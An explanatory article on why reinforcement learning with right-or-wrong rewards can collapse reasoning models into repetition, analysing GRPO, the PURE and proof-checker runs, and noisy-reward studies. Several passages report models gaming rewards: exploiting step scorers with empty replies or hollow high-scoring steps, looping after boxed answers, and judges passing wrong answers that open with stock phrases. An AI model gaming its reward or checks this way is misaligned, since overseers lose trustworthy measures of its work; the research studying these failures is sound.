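# Why training long reasoning on right-or-wrong rewards can collapse into repetition and incoherent text

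## How a right-or-wrong reward trains long reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, and the program compares each final answer with the known one without grading the reasoning. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, so a single reward at the end changes the probability of every word before it. Developers use the method chiefly for mathematics and programming, and it has produced models that reason for thousands of words before they answer. But some runs improve for a while and then suddenly break down, with accuracy falling and the text turning repetitive or ungrammatical. In February 2026, researchers who trained a model to check mathematical proofs proposed that the reward itself causes this, because it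 also reinforces bad reasoning whenever the model's final judgment on a proof happens to be right.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known model of this kind, but OpenAI kept the key details of its training secret. The usual starting point is therefore DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started with a base model and skipped the usual stage in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. They used a fixed prompt template to have the model write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reasoning is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the trace and answer together make up one response. A model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different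 responses. For each question, the researchers drew 16 responses of up to 32,768 tokens each, a limit they later doubled.

A rule-based program then scored the responses. It compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight went to responses that used the tags properly, so the signal did not depend on correctness alone, though it put no constraint on the text between the tags. Over 10,400 training steps, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its responses grew longer throughout, and it began to re-examine its own steps. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) reserve the term "long chain of thought" for traces like these, which are long and also explore several approaches,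 abandon bad ones and correct mistakes.

By 2026 the method was routine. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "the dominant paradigm" for turning a pretrained model into a reasoning model, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reasoning-oriented reinforcement learning as central to the systems of 2024 to 2026. Both are judgements by people in the field, not measurements of how widely the method is used.

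### Group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well a response is going. GRPO drops that model and compares each response with the others to the same question.

Take a question $q$ and let the model produce a group of $G$ responses, $o_1, \dots, o_G$. The program gives response $o_i$ a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is a binary correctness reward. The advantage $A_i$ is the reward minus the group's mean $\mu$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

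$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

Suppose five of eight responses are right. The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375}$, about 0.484. Each right response gets an advantage of $(1-0.625)/0.484$, about +0.77, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.625)/0.484$, about −1.29. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The five positive advantages add up to about +3.87 and the three negative ones to about −3.87.

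The normalized reward for each response depends on how hard the question is. When a fraction $p$ of the responses is right, the closed form in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reduces to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a right response and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. If one response in eight is right, it gets about +2.65, while the seven wrong ones get only −0.38 each. Rare successes on hard questions are therefore reinforced most strongly, whether they came from insight or luck. If all eight responses are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is filled with groups that contain both right and wrong responses.

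GRPO then assigns a response's advantage to every token in it. In the example, each token of a correct response gets +0.77, whether the response is 300 tokens long or 15,000, and even if it contains detours, loops or stray phrases. Each token of a wrong response gets −1.29, even if the reasoning is sound for 14,000 tokens and the error comes only at the end.

The update itself maximises this objective:

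$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right]$$

$$J_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over questions and sampled groups. Response $o_i$ is $L_i$ tokens long and contributes the term $J_i$. Its $t$-th token is $o_{i,t}$, and $o_{i,<t}$ is the tokens before it. The model under training gives the token the probability $\pi_\theta$, and the slightly older version that generated the response gave it $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. The constant $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the clipping, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty $D_{i,t}$. The factor $1/L_i$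 gives a token in a long response less weight than one in a short response.

Sampling is slow, so engineers use each set of sampled responses for several updates. DeepSeek's researchers generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one update for each. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the responses. The probability ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, which starts at 1 and drifts as the model changes, corrects for this difference.

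Clipping limits how much the model can change in response to one round of samples. The function $\mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)$ keeps the ratio unchanged inside that range and otherwise replaces it with the nearer bound. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$, so there is no further incentive to raise that token's probability. Yu and colleagues consider the common setting of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, where the incentive for a token that starts with a probability of 0.01 ends at 0.012. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. Likely tokens can thus become nearly certain while unlikely alternatives barely gain probability, so they raised $\varepsilon$ in the upper bound to 0.28. For a token with a negative advantage, the incentive to lower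 its probability ends when the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$, but clipping sets no upper limit on the ratio. If such a token has become much more probable since sampling, its ratio, and therefore its weight in the update, can grow without bound.

The KL penalty discourages the model from straying far from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. KL divergence measures how far apart the output probabilities of two models are, and GRPO estimates it at each token:

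$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability that the reference model gives to the same token in the same place. The estimate is zero when the two models agree. If the reference model gives a token 0.1 and the current model gives it 0.5, the estimate is about 0.81. Practice varies widely on how much this should count. DeepSeek's researchers set $\beta$ to 0.04 in 2024 and to 0.001 for R1-Zero, where they also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Yu and colleagues dropped the penalty, on the argument that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. In a run like theirs, nothing in the objective pulls the model back.

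A later algorithm, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), keeps the group advantage but changes the ratio. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, compute one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/L_i}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and they clip it once, so the whole response either stays in the update or drops out. They clip at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 in their GRPO comparison run. This range still allows large changes, since an average ratio of 1.0004 over 10,000 tokens makes the whole response about 55 times as probable. They argue that a reward for the whole response calls for a correction at the same level, and that GRPO's token ratios add noise that accumulates over long responses. However, the new ratio may not be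 what helps. When *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed it from the update and kept only the clipping of whole responses, the learning curves mostly overlapped. The paper presents this result as preliminary.

Neither algorithm's advantage depends on whether the trace makes sense. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewards for answers alone can still favour correct reasoning. They give a theoretical account and, using a measure that counts a success only if both the answer and the steps leading to it are right, find that the steps improve early in training. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that on some tasks the trained model's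 answer hardly depended on its trace, and that training without any trace raised accuracy on those tasks about as much. The two findings are compatible if training favours sound reasoning only on tasks that require it. The form of the answer should also matter, because bad reasoning seldom produces the right integer, whereas a proof checker that must return "true" or "false" can be right half the time by guessing at random.

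### What counts as a collapse

Collapse means a sudden, lasting loss of accuracy during training, usually together with degenerate text or a sharp change in response length. Engineers rarely read enough samples to notice it directly, so they track metrics during training. They look first at accuracy on problems outside the training set, because Yu and colleagues found that the final training reward was often only weakly related to that accuracy. Engineers also plot the KL divergence from the reference model, the average response length and the share of responses that hit the length limit. Those responses are truncated, or cut off, and normally count as wrong because they never reach an answer.

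Entropy, the remaining curve, measures how undecided the model is about its next token. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the standard formula,

$$\mathcal{H}_t = -\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}} \pi_\theta(v\mid q,o_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v\mid q,o_{<t}),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. A model that is certain of its next token has an entropy of zero; one that hesitates evenly between two has an entropy of about 0.69. Trouble lies in both directions. Yu and colleagues connect very low entropy with a model that has stopped exploring, and very high entropy with gibberish and repetition.

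*LEGO-RL* (2026) records a training run of a coding agent, a model that works through a programming task in several turns with software tools. As the agent's score on held-out tasks fell from 0.230 to 0.014 over 29 logged steps, the KL term rose from 0.0046 to 0.130, entropy rose from 0.134 to 0.230, and the average response shrank from 12,170 tokens to 2,276. Between steps 17 and 25 the agent in effect stopped working, going from nine turns per task to one.

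Training can also make responses too long. Yeo and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer. Both models' responses grew until they reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy then dropped to near zero. A rising share of truncated responses, which are cut off at the limit, can give some warning of such a collapse. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that truncation of 10 to 15% of responses typically destabilised runs with 768 responses per batch, and that performance did not recover unless someone intervened. Intervention may not be enough. Zheng and colleagues report collapses that they could not undo by going back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and retuning the settings.

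Researchers also use "collapse" for a milder problem, a loss of variety among the model's correct answers. GRPO gives the same advantage to every correct response in a group, so it doesn't reward a model for using four routes to a solution rather than always taking the same one. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies this equal treatment as a source of diversity collapse. The usual symptom is that pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, rises while pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, falls. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time before training, and afterward always solves the first and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 30% to 50%, while its pass@8 falls from 94% to 50%.

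Variety can shrink even when pass@k holds up. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counted the different correct solutions found in eight attempts, across five kinds of task. The average number beyond the first fell at all three model sizes, in some cases while the success rate was improving. Such a model produces less varied solutions, but it still writes coherent text and gets more answers right than before. Its entropy also tends to fall, since entropy collapse means that probability has concentrated on a few tokens, as *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains. In the coding agent's run, by contrast, entropy rose and accuracy fell almost to zero.

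## A mathematics model that collapsed within five updates

Ten months before the researchers with the proof-checking model blamed the reward, *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reported a sudden collapse in a model that solves mathematics problems. Cheng and colleagues gave a similar explanation: training had rewarded long, repetitive responses because their final answers were right. They measured repetition separately in right and wrong responses, so their data show when repetition first coincided with right answers. However, the model's reward did not depend on answers alone.

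### An answer checker and a step scorer

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on about 8,000 competition problems. At each step they drew 64 problems, sampled eight responses per problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long, and made a single update from all 512 responses.

Their method, PURE, can combine two rewards. In the combined version, an answer checker gives the usual reward of 1 or 0 on only a random tenth of the problems, so on average about 50 of the 512 responses in a training step could earn it. A second model, called a process reward model, scores the reasoning in every response. The researchers trained it on solutions in which people had marked each step as correct or incorrect. It treats each block of text between blank lines as a step and should give faulty steps negative scores.

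The usual way to use step scores is to add them up, but in the researchers' tests this led models to write high-scoring steps instead of solving the problem. They let the worst step decide instead. In a response with $n$ steps, they replace the score $r_i$ of each step with

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

where the constant $T$, which they set to 0.1, controls how closely the result follows the minimum. Take a response whose four steps score 0.8, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.7. The third step keeps almost exactly its −0.5, and the other scores shrink to almost nothing. Each token then receives the sum of the new scores from its own step onward, so the first three steps get −0.5 and the fourth gets about 0, before the researchers subtract a baseline computed from the other responses. It follows that text after the worst step does not lower a response's score unless it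 contains something worse still. A model could repeat a line that the scorer finds harmless hundreds of times at no cost.

For the answer reward, Cheng and colleagues compare each response's reward with the average of the other seven and don't divide by the standard deviation. If only one response in eight is right, it gets +1 and each of the others gets −1/7. As in GRPO, every token in a response gets the same amount, but here they add it to the step scores. In the run that collapsed, they had doubled the step scores, so the answer reward counted for relatively less than in their main experiments.

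### From step 360 to step 380

Cheng and colleagues gave each response a repetition score based on its suffixes. A suffix is the text from some point in the response to the end, and the score is based on how many characters or tokens each pair of suffixes shares from the start. In "banana", for example, the suffixes "anana" and "ana" share their first three letters because "ana" occurs twice. The researchers called a response highly repetitive if its score exceeded 0.2. They also tracked the share of responses cut off at 8,192 tokens.

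Repetition and truncation often occur together, but not always. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) prints a response that repeats one meaningless line more than 2,000 times, then ends after 6,465 tokens without being truncated. Another response in the paper repeats a fragment until it reaches the limit, which was also 8,192 tokens.

For the first 360 steps of the PURE run, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than right ones, and training did not collapse. The first right responses that were highly repetitive or truncated appeared at step 361. By step 365, rewards and accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test set, had dropped sharply. The model went through at most five updates, based on about 2,560 responses, between the first warning sign and the collapse. Length, truncation and repetition rose steeply in both right and wrong responses until step 380.

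Cheng and colleagues call the repetitive responses with right answers "pseudo-positive". When the checker rewards one, it gives a false positive reward, meaning a reward for a right final answer reached through malformed or unsound reasoning.

The wrong responses had been repetitive well before the collapse, so repetition in the sampled text was not enough to wreck training. At step 361, the answer reward began to reinforce repetition instead of suppressing it. If a repetitive response is wrong and another in its group is right, the answer reward makes the repetitive text less probable. But once a repetitive response is marked right and some others in its group are not, the reward makes every token in it more probable, including thousands of tokens in a loop. The next batch is then likely to contain more loops, some of them again in responses with right answers.

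Repetition can also disappear during training. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded for correct answers and at first wrote its answer markup several times. The repetition was gone after 15 steps.

Cheng and colleagues' explanation has to account for why the model gave fewer right answers even though right answers earned a reward. Perhaps the model first repeated itself after giving an answer, then began doing so before answering, so its responses hit the length limit without an answer. This would fit the researchers' observation that once training has collapsed, models often repeat themselves until they reach the limit.

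### How a looping response can be marked right

The paper gives no example of a pseudo-positive response, but *ROSS* (2026) describes what one can look like. It examined a 4-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model often derived the correct answer and then kept restating it, and one response repeated "106" until it ran out of tokens. Models usually put a final answer in a box, and one box is enough. On mathematics problems, 84.5% of this model's responses contained at least five boxes, and the average was 628. The median response reached the limit of 16,384 tokens.

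A typical answer checker would pass such a response. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a short program that finds the last complete answer box in a text and compares its contents with the known answer. *Learning to Correct* (2026) uses much the same procedure but also accepts equivalent ways of writing the answer. If the right answer is 106 and the model boxes it 600 times, the last complete box contains 106, so the response earns a reward of 1, as it would with a single box. Truncation normally makes a response wrong, but it makes no difference here because the model has already given the answer before the text is cut off.

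The PURE run is consistent with this. A correct response that was cut off at the length limit must have given its answer before that point, and the text after the answer was unnecessary.

Such a response need not be a lucky guess, since random guesses rarely match an open numerical answer. In the PURE run, the model probably solved the problem properly and then started repeating itself. If so, the run is evidence about the danger of rewarding malformed text, but much weaker evidence about the danger of rewarding unsound reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

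### Doubts about the cause

Training still collapsed when Cheng and colleagues gave pseudo-positive responses a reward of 0 instead of 1, although withholding those rewards should have prevented the collapse if they caused it. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the repetition score misses because it only detects identical text. That is plausible, since the checker would still have rewarded the disguised repetition. But training would also be expected to collapse if the answer reward was not the main cause, and the paper gives no figures that would help decide between the two explanations.

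The timing doesn't settle the matter either. A reward can act only on responses the model has already produced, so it cannot explain why the first repetitive right answers appeared at step 361, after more than 184,000 responses. Perhaps a few very rare responses turned up by chance and training amplified them. Or perhaps something else had already begun to destabilise the model, and the repetitive answers were an early symptom. It is hard to tell because the paper closely analyses only one such run.

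The step scores are a plausible cause of the collapse. They applied to every response, with double weight, while only about a tenth of responses could earn the answer reward. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their step scorer did not mark loops as faults, because its training data contained none. A model used as a judge can even give repetitive text better scores. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, a student model learns from a teacher model's assessment of the student's own responses, and the teacher's signal favoured some of the long, repetitive ones.

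*Stop Summation* also does not specify whether its curves for right responses cover the whole batch or only the problems on which the checker gave rewards, so it is unclear how many pseudo-positive responses were rewarded for their answers. The researchers could have measured the whole batch, since their published training records, *Logs of PURE*, include counts of correct answers even for runs that did not reward them. If the curves do cover the whole batch, most of the pseudo-positive responses probably received no reward for being right, and any encouragement to repeat came from the step scores.

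Still, the collapse at step 365 differed from the usual ways of exploiting a step scorer, because rewards and accuracy fell together. Elsewhere in the paper, models learned to plan without solving anything, to pack a whole solution into one step, or to give an empty or irrelevant reply such as "Thank you." When a model trained only on step scores began giving such replies at step 270, its step reward rose while it gave fewer correct answers.

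The best comparison comes from *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026), which used the PURE code to train the same Qwen2.5-7B model with the same batch size and length limit. Its three runs that rewarded only right answers all lasted the full 532 steps, well past the point where the PURE run collapsed, and the resulting models averaged 74.1% on MATH-500. When the rewards came instead from a step scorer trained on human labels, training failed differently, and responses became empty or extremely short. Adding answer rewards on a tenth of the problems didn't reliably delay this failure, and in one run with a smaller model it came sooner.

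More answer rewards also seem to have helped in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. *Logs of PURE* reports that a model trained with the older rule of adding up step scores collapsed with 800 known answers but trained stably with 8,000. The model collapsed because it exploited the step scores, so this is only indirect evidence about repetition.

The answer-only runs did not collapse, even though they gave the checker about ten times as many chances to reward a looping response. Either those runs almost never produced such responses, or rewarding a few is not enough to make a run collapse without some other source of instability.

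## Whether rewarding lucky answers is enough to cause collapse

Rewarding lucky answers is probably not enough to make a run collapse, because the same reward also penalizes bad traces that reach wrong answers. On most problems, bad traces should reach wrong answers more often than good ones do, so training should make bad traces rarer. Exceptions are easier to find in proof checking, which has only two possible verdicts, than in ordinary mathematics.

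Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), the researchers who trained the proof-checking model, argue in *ProofVerifier* that rewarding lucky answers causes collapse. Their model reads a problem and a proposed proof, writes a long trace and ends with a verdict of true or false. Before a collapse, they saw traces with loops, repeated phrases and abrupt conclusions. In their account, malformed traces sometimes end in the right verdict and so get a positive advantage, which makes such traces more frequent until the model degenerates.

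### From a lucky verdict to a collapse

Some malformed traces almost certainly end in the right verdict. In one stretch of training, a second model that screened the text for oddities flagged 0.6% to 2.0% of responses, and with only two possible verdicts, some of those must have been right. Yang and colleagues say this happens "occasionally" but don't give a rate.

A lucky response also gets a positive advantage, as long as another response in its group is wrong. GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly, so it reinforces lucky verdicts most on proofs that the checker usually misjudges.

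The weak step is the claim that rewarding lucky answers makes malformed traces more frequent, because this leaves out the malformed traces that get the answer wrong. Suppose 80% of the responses to a prompt are right, so that a right response gets +0.5 and a wrong one gets −2. Malformed traces that are right half the time get −0.75 on average, so training makes them rarer even though half of them earn a reward.

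### When a malformed trace pays

A simple model, worked out here and not taken from any of the papers, gives the general condition. For a single prompt, let $m$ be the share of responses with malformed traces. They are right with probability $q$ (a probability here, not the question as in the GRPO formula), and clean ones are right with probability $p$. The average reward is

$$\mu = mq + (1-m)p$$

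and the two kinds of trace differ from it by

$$q-\mu = (1-m)(q-p), \qquad p-\mu = -m(q-p).$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the size of these numbers but not their sign. On average, then, the update favours malformed traces only when $q$ exceeds $p$. If each update multiplies the probability of each kind by the exponential of its average advantage times a step size $\eta$, the odds of a malformed trace go from $m/(1-m)$ to

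$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\; e^{\,\eta\,(q-p)/\sigma}.$$

The model ignores clipping and the KL penalty, gives every response equal weight and treats "malformed" and "clean" as two fixed kinds.

The last step of the argument also has a problem. Malformed traces spread only where they are right more often than clean ones, so their spread raises the average reward there, whereas a collapse lowers accuracy. Something else must therefore cause the drop. A habit might increase reward on some prompts and then carry over to others where it does not. Or the traces might get worse as they multiply, for example if repetitive loops that used to come after the answer start to come before it.

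### Where a proof checker could gain by guessing

Yang and colleagues give figures from which one can estimate $p$. Their test set has 141 correct proofs and 97 incorrect ones. Before training, their 8-billion-parameter model rejected 53.3% of the proofs that rest on unjustified assumptions, 42.7% of those with gaps in the logic and 41.3% of those with invented conclusions. Weighted by how common each type of error is, that comes to about 44% of the incorrect proofs. The model scored 71.6% on the whole test set, so it must have accepted about 91% of the correct proofs, along with about 56% of the incorrect ones.

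On incorrect proofs, a coin flip does better than the model's own reasoning, and a hasty "false" is always right. On correct proofs, the model's reasoning does better than both. The overall effect therefore depends on the share of correct proofs in the training data, which is about two thirds (13,901 of 20,904, from adding up the paper's breakdown). The table shows $q-p$ in percentage points for three habits that ignore the proof, assuming the untrained model is as accurate on the training proofs as on the test set.

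| Habit | Incorrect proofs | Correct proofs | Whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | +6 | −41 | −25 |
| Always answer "false" | +56 | −91 | −41 |
| Always answer "true" | −44 | +9 | −8 |

All three lose reward over the whole training set. A checker could gain reward by guessing only on the incorrect proofs, but it would have to identify them first, and then it could just reject them. It might still learn to recognise proofs that are too hard for it. If its reasoning on those proofs is no more accurate than a guess, a malformed trace doesn't lower its expected reward.

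The "always true" strategy loses the least. If proofs of each kind are equally hard, dividing by the standard deviation brings it almost to break-even, at about −0.08 compared with −0.88 for the coin flip. This fits what the researchers saw early in training, when their checkers tended to accept proofs too readily and in short responses. The bad habit most likely to take hold is therefore quick approval, which may not look odd.

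Accuracy varies from proof to proof around these averages. If the model accepts a particular incorrect proof nine times in ten, $p$ is 0.1 and a coin flip is far more accurate. Malformed traces may start to spread on such proofs. But the coin flip's advantage should shrink with training. The same arithmetic puts the trained 8-billion-parameter checker's accuracy at about 57% on incorrect proofs and 90% on correct ones. Nearly all of its improvement came on incorrect proofs, and by the end it was more accurate than a coin flip on both kinds.

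The speed of the collapse, often 5 to 10 steps from the first visible oddities, is also hard to explain. For malformed traces to go from 1% of responses to half in that time, their odds would have to grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5 at every step. Coin-flipping has only a small advantage on incorrect proofs, so a step size large enough to spread it at even the slower rate would multiply the odds of a hasty "false" on the same proofs by about 70 in one step. The model would have learned to reject every proof long before malformed guesswork became widespread.

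Guessing is rewarded much less often when problems are open-ended. On AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a model that solves only a tenth of them does a hundred times better by reasoning than by guessing. As a proof checker's accuracy falls toward 50% in a run that has begun to go wrong, the penalty for guessing shrinks to zero, so the reward no longer pushes the model back toward careful work. A model that solves open-ended problems reaches that point only if it stops solving them altogether.

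### Bad traces that cost nothing

Some malformed traces are as accurate as clean ones. If a model starts looping only after it has given its answer, the looping can't make the answer wrong, so $q$ equals $p$. On average, the reward then makes the habit neither more nor less common, so whether it spreads depends on chance.

Chance matters most when malformed traces are rare. Yang and colleagues covered about 18,000 proofs in 300 steps, or 60 per step. If each proof got eight responses, the flagged share would be 3 to 10 malformed traces per step. In the earlier example, right responses get +0.5 and wrong ones −2, so three malformed traces that are each right half the time gain overall only if all three are right, which happens one time in eight. With ten traces, at least nine would have to be right, and the chance drops to about 1%. If malformed traces are as accurate as clean ones, at 80%,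 three of them gain about half the time. Luck can therefore help a harmless-looking fault start to spread. But as the fault becomes more common, good and bad luck average out, so chance does not explain a steep rise over several steps in a row.

Unequal token weights could change this result. In the same example, malformed traces that are right half the time would spread if the rewarded ones counted more than four times as much in the update as the punished ones. That could happen if rewarded and punished traces differ greatly in length.

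### Why answer-only rewards can favour sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues reach the same inequality while explaining how training can favour correct reasoning. They divide traces into logically correct and incorrect ones, and call the probability of a right answer $\alpha$ after a correct trace and $\beta$ after an incorrect one. They assume that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, because a pretrained model already has enough knowledge for sound reasoning to lead to right answers more often. They call this assumption the "Logic Prior". If it holds, and if groups are large and rewards vary within each group, they prove that correct traces have a positive expected advantage and incorrect ones a negative expected advantage. GRPO should then make correct traces steadily more common, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

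The theorem does not cover every fault that matters in a collapse. A trace that loops after a valid solution may contain all the right logic, so sorting traces by correctness reveals little about looping. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, because a model may have learned biases or false beliefs that happen to lead to right answers. They suspect that such cases made DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces hard to read and prone to mixing languages.

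To test the theory, they needed a measure that gives no credit for lucky answers. Suppose that a model gives $G$ responses to a question, of which $D$ have both a right answer and a correct trace. The chance that at least one of $K$ responses drawn from these is right in both respects is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}.$$

Ordinary pass@K uses the number of right answers in place of $D$. If four of eight responses have the right answer but only one of those has a correct trace, pass@2 is 79% and CoT-Pass@2 is 25%.

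The study compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with a version trained by the DAPO method. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@K when given enough attempts. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts, which suggests that many of the base model's later correct answers were guesses. The difference was smaller on two easier test sets, and training did not improve results on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

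They also repeated the DAPO training and examined the traces as it progressed. Reasoning improved early, but many flaws survived. After 400 steps, the model answered most training questions correctly nearly every time, yet for the median question only about 70% of the right answers came with correct traces. Once every response to a question is right, the reward can no longer remove the remaining flaws.

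Some of the best evidence that luck isn't a sufficient cause is that the model kept its accuracy even though, for the median question, about three in ten rewarded responses contained unsound reasoning. That is many times the share of malformed text in the proof checker's run. Unsound reasoning may be less dangerous than malformed text, because a trace with one mistake can still be mostly good reasoning. When the researchers fine-tuned the base model on traces from successive stages of training, later traces produced better test scores, even those with identifiable errors.

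Wen and colleagues judged the traces with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model from which Yang and colleagues trained their smallest checker. In Yang and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B accepted more than half of the incorrect proofs. Solutions to AIME problems may be easier to judge than full proofs, and Wen and colleagues ran the judge several times on each trace and inspected some cases by hand. But if the judge was still too lenient, even more of the rewarded responses were unsound than it found, and the run did not collapse despite them.

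### Training on wrong rewards

Another way to test how much harm undeserved rewards do is to introduce errors on purpose. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a faulty answer checker by two rates. The false positive rate $\rho_0$ is the chance that a wrong answer earns a reward, and the false negative rate $\rho_1$ is the chance that a right answer earns none. These false positives are mistakes about the answer, unlike a reward for a right answer with bad reasoning. If $R^*$ is the reward that a response deserves and $\tilde R$ the one it gets, then

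$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid R^*] = (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,R^* + \rho_0.$$

Random errors thus shrink the gap between right and wrong answers without reversing it, as long as the two rates add up to less than 1. At the settings in their main test, a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, 70% of the gap remains. The same formula applies to lucky answers if only sound reasoning deserves the reward. The false positive rate is then $\beta$ and the false negative rate is $1-\alpha$, so the condition becomes Wen's assumption that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$.

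The picture changes when errors go with a recognisable style. Cai and colleagues show this by splitting the expected update into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[wG\mid R^*] = \mathbb{E}[w\mid R^*]\,\mathbb{E}[G\mid R^*] + \mathrm{Cov}(w,G\mid R^*).$$

Here $w$ is the weight a response gets from its observed reward, and $G$ is the direction that moves the model's parameters to make the response more likely. The covariance is zero when errors are random, but if the checker tends to pass a certain kind of text, the covariance pushes the model toward that kind of text, whether or not its answers are right.

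A bad style can then earn more reward than a clean one even if it is less accurate. Suppose that clean responses are right 70% of the time and responses in the bad style 30% of the time, but the checker passes two thirds of the wrong answers in the bad style. The bad style then earns a reward 77% of the time, compared with 70% for the clean style. A pass rate that high is realistic for some judges. Cai and colleagues cite work in which language models used as judges passed between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

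In one of their experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with rewards whose errors depended on the answer's format. The false positive rate was 0.2 throughout, but the false negative rate was 0.05 for answers in the standard format and 0.45 for risky formats, such as decimals or answers without a box. They computed each error from the text itself, so identical responses would always get the same mark. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it. Two methods that correct for the known error rates reached 31.2% and 31.9% with the same faulty rewards, but these methods also changed how the advantage is calculated, so the correction may not account for all of the improvement.

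The result is worse than the simple model predicts, because a right answer was still more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one in either format. But the decline is modest and falls short of a collapse. The experiment also tests style mainly by withholding rewards from right answers, whereas the proof-checking hypothesis concerns rewards given to bad text. Their experiments with a real judge come closer to testing that hypothesis. Llama-3.2-3B scored 12.6% before training, 15.9% after training with a rule-based checker, and 8.7% after training with a small language model as the judge. The three other models improved with the same judge, though less than with the rule-based checker.

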